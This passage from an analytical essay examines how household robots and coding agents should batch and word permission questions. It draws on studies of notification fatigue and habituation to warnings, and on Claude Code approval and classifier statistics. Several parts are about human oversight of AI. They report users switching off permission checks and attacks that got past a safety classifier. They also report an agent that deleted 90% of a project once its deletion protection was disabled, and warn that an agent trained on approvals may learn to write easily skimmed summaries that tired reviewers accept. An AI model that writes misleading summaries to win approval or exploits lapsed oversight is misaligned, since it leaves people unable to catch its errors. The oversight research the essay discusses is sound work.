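|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Inattention (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |

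Three batches a day made people more attentive and less stressed than normal delivery. Hourly batches made them feel less interrupted but had no other reliable benefit. If the same is true of robots, grouping questions into hourly batches would achieve little. A robot with 20 questions a day would do better to ask about seven at a time, at breakfast, after school and after dinner.

Getting no notifications made people more anxious and no more attentive, although they could check their messages whenever they liked. A robot that writes its decisions in a log and never mentions them could have the same effect. Getting notifications in three batches a day didn't significantly increase anxiety, but it made people worry more about missing something.

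The benefits were moderate. Fitz and colleagues compared the groups on more than 20 measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. People may care more about missing a friend's message than about missing a robot's question about a jigsaw, so both the relief and the worry may be smaller with a robot. The study measured how people felt, not how carefully they dealt with their messages.

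### Three questions together or one a minute

Kwon and colleagues compared two schedules for delivering a robot's questions. On each schedule, twenty volunteers each answered three yes/no questions from a simulated robot looking for an object. On one, they waited almost three minutes and then got all three questions about five seconds apart. On the other, they got a question every minute. They could do other work while they waited, and a sound played when a question was ready.

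Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred to get the questions together, and 12 answered faster that way. The median reply took 5.28 seconds in a batch and 6.27 seconds when the questions were spread out. These results are weak evidence because the group was small. If grouping made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about one time in nine, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. People may also have answered faster in a batch only because they were already looking at the screen when the second and third questions appeared.

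We can't tell from the experiment whether people thought as carefully about questions in a batch. Kwon and colleagues told participants that wrong answers were acceptable and didn't score the replies. They also kept a picture of the object on the screen throughout, so nobody had to remember anything.

Memory mattered more in *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of household tidying. Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 put away everyday objects in a mock home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. In one round, the robot asked about each object as they handled it (for example, whose cup it was). In another, it saved its questions until they had finished and moved away from the table. When the robot saved its questions, people reported a greater need to recall what they had been doing (5.33 versus 3.56 on a seven-point scale). They also felt somewhat less interrupted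 (2.28 versus 3.20), though the evidence for that difference is tentative. Eleven people preferred being asked during the task, five preferred being asked afterward, and two preferred a round in which they decided for themselves what to tell the robot.

The robots in the two studies interrupted people doing different things, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about what people prefer. Kwon's robot interrupted unrelated work, while Hu's asked about an object the person was holding. A household robot could therefore ask about a cup while someone is holding it and save questions about things elsewhere for later. When it asks later, it should show a photo of where the thing was. One of Hu's participants showed engaged judgment by going back to the table to look at an object before answering, but a tired parent on the sofa is more likely to guess. Hu and colleagues did not measure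 whether the answers were accurate.

### Whether plans get more thought

Approving a whole plan takes only one answer, and there is some evidence that people give that answer more thought. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, which the company interprets as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

A plan also has more places to go wrong. If users object to any given step 3% of the time, and their objections are independent, they will reject a plan with n steps

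1 − 0.97ⁿ

of the time. For 16 steps, that is 39%. Users could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures while giving each step of a plan no more thought than they give a single request. In that case, an unsafe step would be just as likely to get through in a plan as by itself.

Taste could also explain much of the gap. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, just as a family might say "not the jigsaw". Rejecting a plan before work starts is also easier than refusing a single action, which holds up a half-finished job. And people who ask to see plans may be more careful to begin with. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected the plans.

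Reflex alone, however, can't explain why users reject 39% of plans. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If users paid as little attention to plans, they would reject about 14% of them even if every plan were dangerous. So they are probably reading plans closely enough to find something they dislike, though real users may differ from paid testers. They may still miss hazards. For example, a father who reads the tidying plan to protect his jigsaw may approve the stool and the open window.

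Researchers could settle the question by planting the same unsafe step in a plan for some people and in a single request for others. They would also have to count how many safe steps each group refused. Hsu and colleagues would also have evaluators check whether the approval screen showed the consequences of each action. Forcing questions might direct people's attention to a plan's errors, although Ghosh and colleagues' results leave that uncertain. Until researchers run such a test, a robot can use plans to find out what the family wants, but should ask separately about any step it flags as possibly unsafe.

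### Permission for next time

People who tire of requests often stop them altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

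A household could create an equally broad rule by accident. When someone says "yes, bin it" about a pizza leaflet, they may mean that leaflet, all leaflets or anything on the doormat. Pathak and Krishna raise this problem for people who correct a failing robot, because the correction may be a one-time rescue or something the robot should reuse. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot say what it has stored, including qualifications such as "usually", and ask when an answer could describe either one occasion or a lasting habit. One participant in their study complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't reveal what the robot had remembered.

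The robot should therefore apply "bin it" only to that leaflet unless someone agrees to more. If it asks for a standing permission, it should name the objects, the place and an end date: "May I bin takeaway menus from the doormat until the end of March?" The permission should also be able to shrink, unlike the "always allow" buttons that Wang and colleagues criticise. For example, it could lapse whenever somebody takes a menu back out of the bin.

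### How many questions, and how old

Anthropic's testers each had to spot one bad request among many routine ones. A bad item in a list can be just as hard to spot, though a list shows all the items at once. To work out how long a list should be, suppose that someone checks the first item properly 80% of the time and gives each later item 90% as much attention as the one before. Suppose also that an interruption takes 20 seconds and that the robot is wrong about one item in 100.

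| Questions in the batch | Items checked properly | Average loss per question if a mistake takes 2 minutes to fix | Average loss per question if it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20.2 seconds | 23.6 seconds |
| 6 | 62% | 3.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| 12 | 48% | 2.3 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| 20 | 35% | 1.8 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

Longer lists are always better when mistakes are trivial, but most of the saving comes from the first six questions. If a mistake takes half an hour to fix, about six questions is best, because in longer lists the extra errors outweigh the interruptions avoided. The attention figures are guesses that a manufacturer could replace with results from planted checks. Six questions is a sensible starting point, with the most doubtful one first, where people are most likely to read it.

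An "approve all" button undoes much of this, since it turns six questions back into a single permission request that someone can grant without reading. A "leave everything where it is" button saves as much effort and can do little harm, provided the robot lists only questions with a safe default.

Some dangers appear only when two answers combine, as with the stool and the window. A list of n items contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so six items make 15 pairs and 12 items make 66. Listing the items together gives people a chance to notice a dangerous pair that they would miss if the questions came hours apart. But people are unlikely to check every pair, so the robot has to work out what the room would look like after all the changes, take any pair that looks dangerous off the list, and ask about that combination separately.

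Answers also go out of date. If a fact stays true for an average time T and changes at random, the chance that it has changed after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). To keep that chance below 5%, the robot must act within about T/20. An answer about a jumper that someone owns for two years is good for about five weeks. If people rearrange the living room every two hours in the evening, an answer about where the stool should go is good for about six minutes.

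A time limit on answers isn't enough, because the toddler may wake up one minute after the mother says the window can stay open. Pathak and Krishna note that a reply has to be tied to the state from which the robot resumes. The robot could save a picture of the room with each answer and ask again if anything relevant has changed. It should also check for changes before asking a question. One of Hu's participants had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a robot should postpone or drop a question that is no longer timely.

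These limits rule out some questions that look minor, such as "Has anyone used the left ring in the last half hour?" The robot could save this for an after-dinner list, since the plastic board can wait in the rack. But if it gets a truthful "no" at seven o'clock and puts the board on the hob at eight, somebody may have made tea in between and left the ring hot.

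## How the effects fade, who bears the effort, and when not to ask at all

Most experiments with question designs last less than an hour, but a family may live with its robot for years. A question that makes the cook stop and think in the first week may get an automatic answer by the second month. People may also switch off questions that tire them, or leave one patient person in the house to answer them all.

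### Three weeks of warnings on a phone

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues point out in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that habituation builds up over days, but that earlier studies of security warnings had measured it only within single sessions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report two longer experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

In one study, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days and looked at pictures of computer warnings. Each warning appeared four times a day, for three seconds each time. The brain's visual areas responded less with each repetition, and the average number of points on each warning where people's eyes settled fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. A night's rest restored some of this attention, but not enough to stop the decline. Half the warnings always looked the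 same. Attention fell more slowly for the other half, which varied by turning red, gaining a symbol, or wobbling or growing as they appeared.

People in a scanner can't refuse anything, so the researchers also ran a field experiment on students' own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must always refuse, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data. They also knew they could lose their course credit for approving too many risky apps.

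The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, about a third of them for risky apps. One group's warnings always looked the same. The other group saw 16 designs, half of them animated, and the researchers introduced a new set of four every four days. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, the group with unchanging warnings refused 55%, while the group with changing warnings refused 76%.

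The changing designs slowed the decline without stopping it. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of refusing a risky app halved about every 26 warnings when the look stayed the same and about every 58 when it changed. At 4.7 warnings a day, that is roughly five or six days with a fixed design and 12 with a changing one. A robot that asked 40 questions a day would reach 58 in a day and a half. The model shouldn't be extrapolated that far, because the odds of refusal also roughly doubled after a day's rest, and nobody knows whether the decline levels off after three weeks. Even so, changing a robot's wording would probably only delay the decline.

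Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of the group with changing warnings, which continued to refuse risky apps more often than the other group. Their reply explains the gap between the groups well, but experience could still have caused the decline that both groups shared. The analysis also leaves out how often students refused safe apps, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown.

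A robot could vary its voice, the order of its sentences or where it stands. Its most urgent alarm should stay the same, because people have to recognise it instantly. Variation may also confuse a resident with poor sight or a failing memory, who relies on the robot always asking the same way.

### Making people handle the important words

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested stronger measures than changing how a question looks. These measures block the risky button until the person has waited or interacted with the most important text.

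Researchers paid 872 online workers to answer the same pop-up box as often as they could for five minutes. One line in the box counted the boxes dismissed so far, and the only available button was "yes". Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

| Type of box | Noticed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14% |
| Key line in high-contrast colours | 15% |
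| Highlight, then a five-second wait | 59% |
| Mouse swipe across the key line | 58% |
| Retyping the key line | 73% |

People dismissed the plain box faster and so saw it more often, but it did no better (13%) when the change came after only 22 repetitions. The colours worked well in an earlier experiment where each person saw only one box, so their benefit may depend on novelty. The blocking designs may have had an unfair advantage here, because people who found them annoying had more reason to look for a way out.

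The same paper also shows a downside of blocking. In one experiment, 2,277 people reached a box asking to install software from either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain box, 61% installed the fake and 63% the genuine version, so the publisher's name hardly affected their answers. When they had to retype the name, 32% installed the fake and 60% the genuine one, a clear gain in judgment with a small loss of useful installations.

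A smaller experiment, in which a game asked for access to the computer, went less well. Retyping cut approval of a dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approval of a harmless one from 57% to 23%. Many people apparently gave up. If a family gives up on the robot's question, the robot leaves their board intact but doesn't clear the counter.

Everyone in the five-minute task had already seen many boxes, so the task couldn't measure how much attention each design had lost. A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in *Harder to Ignore?* with groups that had seen few. With a plain box, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the blocking designs also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the key text did not.

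For a robot, the nearest equivalent is re-entry. The resistance to fading is encouraging, but it was observed in sessions lasting minutes. In the best long-term result, the hospital pause tested by Green and colleagues kept about five-sixths of its initial effect after two years. A kitchen robot would ask far more often than most doctors open the wrong record, and its questions would vary more, so we can't tell from either result what a family would do after a year.

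### Switching the questions off

Query design can't protect users who have turned the queries off, and 62% of Claude Code users had done so at some point, at least for shell commands. Standing rules can have nearly the same effect. Anthropic reports that about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run essentially any command.

Turning prompts off lowers the catch rate further. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, the overall rate would be about 10%. Some users may have had good reasons to do this, such as working on a disposable copy of their files, and Anthropic doesn't break down their motives. But one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted automatic screening because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks.

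*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without approval. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection to let the agent tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A father who turns off the robot's questions about the kitchen because of one annoying evening could make the same mistake, since the setting will stay in place after that evening is over.

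Browser designers face a similar choice when somebody dismisses a warning about an insecure website. Weinberger (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, found that eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember the decision. Asking again about what a person considers a false alarm makes the browser less trustworthy without making anyone safer, but people sometimes change their minds. A robot's off switch, like a standing permission, could therefore expire, perhaps at the end of the evening.

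The family may also be tired of notifications and warnings from other devices before the robot asks anything. Vance and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 26 notifications a day for the average Android user. They also summarise a laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

### Who gets asked

Repeated requests can also make people stop helping. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had 140 people go from room to room in a virtual office, fixing computers. A mail robot that didn't know the building sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. People led it to the right place after 29.3% of the 1,260 requests, clicked "can't help" after 21.3% and ignored 45.3%.

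The researchers fitted a model to these replies. For an average person, it gives the following chances of helping:

| How busy the person is | Robot asks at one meeting in five | Robot asks at every meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and still finish | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time for their own work | 7% | Under 1% |

Frequent asking did no measurable harm when people were free, but it did when they were busy. People also differed enormously in how helpful they were. In the middle row, with a robot that asks every time, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would agree 58% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less helpful than average would agree about 1% of the time.

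In this office, saying yes meant walking the robot to its room, so people who wanted to get rid of it ignored it. At home, saying yes is the quickest way to get rid of a permission request, so busy people may approve it reflexively instead of ignoring it as they did in the office. This is a guess, because Nanavati and colleagues measured whether people helped, not how carefully they judged anything.

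In a second study with 100 people, a robot that took account of both busyness and personal helpfulness asked less often and got more help than versions that ignored one or the other. It asked 7.8 times on average and got help 3.8 times. The version that ignored personal differences asked 9.6 times and got help 3.3 times, and the one that ignored busyness asked 10.4 times and got help 3.5 times.

But a robot that learns who is helpful will keep asking that person. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women disproportionately, citing research in which women tended to be more altruistic, or people expected them to be. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. In a family, the robot might then ask the son about his own jigsaw, rather than asking the mother about everything because she always replies.

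### Residents for whom a question costs more

Participants averaged 22 years old in Vance's field experiment, about 30 in the pop-up studies and 38 in the virtual office. Many of the people who would benefit most from a household robot are older, disabled or ill, and the results may not hold for them.

The effort of checking the hob varies widely. If a melted board takes 30 minutes to scrape off and a check reveals a hot ring four times in five, the check is worth making when the chance that the ring is hot exceeds the time the check takes divided by 1,440 seconds (four-fifths of 30 minutes).

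| Resident | Time to check the ring | Chance of heat that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the kitchen | 15 seconds | 1 in 96 |
| Someone upstairs | 90 seconds | 1 in 16 |
| Someone who uses a walking frame | 5 minutes | 1 in 5 |

The times are illustrative. After the robot has seen a pan on the ring, the chance that it is hot is 20%, below the last resident's exact threshold of just under 21%. Asking him to check is therefore not worth his time, even before counting the risk that he falls on the way, so the robot should use the rack.

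A resident with dementia may answer "no" when the robot asks if anyone has cooked, because she has forgotten making soup. The robot should ask her about something in front of her, or rely on a sensor. Somebody with a speech impairment may find a multiple-choice screen easier than an open question. A blind resident can't use the photograph of the pan.

Other limits change during the day. A parent holding a crying baby has no free hand to test the glass and may not hear the second half of a sentence. After a night shift, even someone who normally enjoys hard thinking (a high scorer on Need for Cognition) may be too tired for it. The robot could treat "not now" as a complete answer, stop the action, and save the question for the morning if it can wait. If it keeps repeating the question, the person will eventually say yes just to end the asking.

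### Better screening or more alert people

By 2026, the low catch rates had led to two opposing proposals for software agents. In August, Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers should redesign the work so that people can pay attention again.

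Besides the tester experiment, Anthropic cites a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety system had flagged them for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, rated 7 or higher on a ten-point scale, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically screened ones. A 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower with automatic screening at every severity level.

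The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, which could produce some of the gap even if both methods were equally good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged screened sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the screened sessions would contain more serious harm overall. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind.

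In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the paradox that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues start from this paradox and argue that approving an agent's actions weakens the abilities that approval requires. The approvals may also mislead the agent's developers. If they train the agent on approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

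Their remedies include cognitive forcing functions, which deliberately add friction, and checks that use planted errors. Employers would also enforce breaks and rotate people between assisted and unassisted work. Somebody who missed a planted error might get a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to pass the tests without paying more attention to anything else. The paper proposes these remedies but doesn't test whether they work together.

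A defender of screening can reply that Anthropic's testers would have to become attentive enough to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match its classifier, and that users were already avoiding prompts much less demanding than those Mitchell and colleagues propose. Developers can also repair a classifier. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had got through, Anthropic gave its classifier more context, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A family doesn't improve so quickly. It also has no shift manager to rotate people, and someone who lives alone has nobody to rotate with.

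Mitchell and colleagues' best reply is that Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering a poorly designed prompt. In the pop-up experiment, retyping one line raised the share of people who noticed a change from 14% to 73%. Noticing a sentence is easier than judging a command, but the same people can clearly do much better with a different design. A classifier also leaves people with only the hard cases, after hours in which they had no reason to follow what the agent was doing.

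Bainbridge's paradox is less severe in a home than in an office, at least at first. A programmer who hasn't read the agent's code may know nothing about it, but a family still uses its kitchen and usually knows who made soup. As the robot takes over the cooking, the family knows less about what happens there.

Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but he notes that the classifier still misses 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Applied to a robot, this could mean preventing it from lifting anything over the hob, so that it never needs to ask permission to do so, but that restriction would also prevent it from cooking.

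### What only a resident knows

A classifier can use only the information it receives, and many facts that determine whether a household action is harmful aren't visible. An infrared thermometer could detect a hot ring, but no sensor could detect that the scruffy board belongs to a neighbour who wants it back tomorrow, that the envelope on the floor has a dead relative's handwriting on it and must never go in the bin, or that tonight's guest is allergic to nuts. The robot might work out some of these facts from messages and calendars, but the family would then give up some privacy in order to be asked fewer questions.

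Plans are even harder to detect. A parent may have left the stairgate open because she is about to carry the baby down, and the window open because the paint is drying. A robot that closes both would be following sensible rules but would still be wrong about one of them.

Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case on such matters, because the robot needs a person however good its classifier is. For heat, smoke and weight, a good sensor is more dependable than a resident's attention, and it works at night. The two sides also disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require human judgment, and Anthropic's system goes back to asking the user when the agent can't find an acceptable way to proceed.

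### Three policies for 40 queries a day

Suppose a robot has 40 queries a day, and one in 400, or one every ten days, concerns something unsafe. The robot could ask permission every time, ask a content question every time, or screen its own plans and ask content questions only about the suspicious ones. The figures for effort and attention below are assumptions.

| Policy | Questions a day | Seconds per answer | Share of hazards caught by people when asked | Total time a day | Share of all hazards caught |
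|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission requests | 40 | 3 | 5% | 120 seconds | 5% |
| Content questions | 40 | 15 | 50% | 600 seconds | 50% |
| Screening, then content questions | 4 | 15 | 50% | 60 seconds | 45% |

The screening in the last row sends 90% of the hazards to people, who catch half of them, so 45% of all hazards are caught. Each question is also more worthwhile, because about one in 44 now concerns a real hazard.

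Permission requests are the worst choice on these numbers. They take twice as much time as screening and catch a ninth as many hazards. The choice between screening and asking a content question about everything depends on how long a missed hazard would take to put right. Asking about everything takes an extra 90 minutes every ten days and catches an extra 0.05 hazards, so the family spends 30 hours for each additional hazard caught. That would be too long to spend preventing a melted board that takes half an hour to scrape off, but reasonable for a fire that takes 500 hours to put right.

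The ranking changes with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Permission requests | Content questions | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening passes on only 60% of hazards | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| People catch 70% when asked only four times a day | 5% | 50% | 63% |
| The family switches off 40-question policies a quarter of the time | 4% | 38% | 45% |
| Answers to content questions fade as much as refusals did with unchanging app warnings | 5% | 32% | 28% |
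| Content questions work only for hazards the robot suspects | 5% | 45% | 45% |

The quality of the screening matters most. If it misses four hazards in ten, the family saves nine minutes a day but loses much of its protection, and won't notice because the robot never asks about those hazards.

Avoidance counts against asking about everything, which remains the better option only if the family leaves the questions on at least 90% of the time. In Claude Code, 75% of sessions began with prompts on. The effect of asking four questions a day would fade too, since the students saw only about five warnings a day and still refused far fewer risky apps by the end.

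The original comparison ignored that content questions cover only the hazard the robot suspects. Once the last row of the table accounts for this limit, asking about everything loses its five-point lead and takes ten times as long with no benefit. Stating the plan before each question would restore some of the lead, but only if the person is still paying attention by question 37.

Some people take much longer than 15 seconds to answer. The resident with the walking frame would spend 20 minutes a day on four checks of the hob, and more than three hours on 40.

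### Leaving the question out

A robot can do better than all three policies by not asking when it already has a safe alternative. Suppose that half of the four suspicious queries have one, such as the drying rack, and that half of the hazards that the screening detects are among them. If the robot takes the alternative each time, it prevents all of those hazards and people still catch half of the rest:

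0.90 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 68%.

The family spends 30 seconds a day answering two questions but puts up with about two needless detours, such as the robot putting a board in the rack when the hob would have been fine. This saves effort only if people don't mind finding things in the second-best place and the robot is right that the alternative is safe.

Some actions should be off limits even if somebody would approve them. Anthropic puts sending code or secrets to an outside destination in this category. Its classifier always blocks this, and a user who really wants to do it must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. A robot could similarly refuse to mix cleaning products rather than ask, so that nobody can approve it by reflex. Anyone who disagrees would have to mix them by hand.

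That rule is much harsher on a resident who can't do the job by hand. If she depends on the robot to fetch her tablets, leaving them in the cupboard is not a safe alternative, just as a hard stop on prescriptions was not safe for the patients whose treatment it delayed. The robot has to ask her, or someone she has chosen, a question they can answer from where they are. If it can't read the label, it can hold the bottle up to the camera and ask which tablets she is due to take before it suggests a name.
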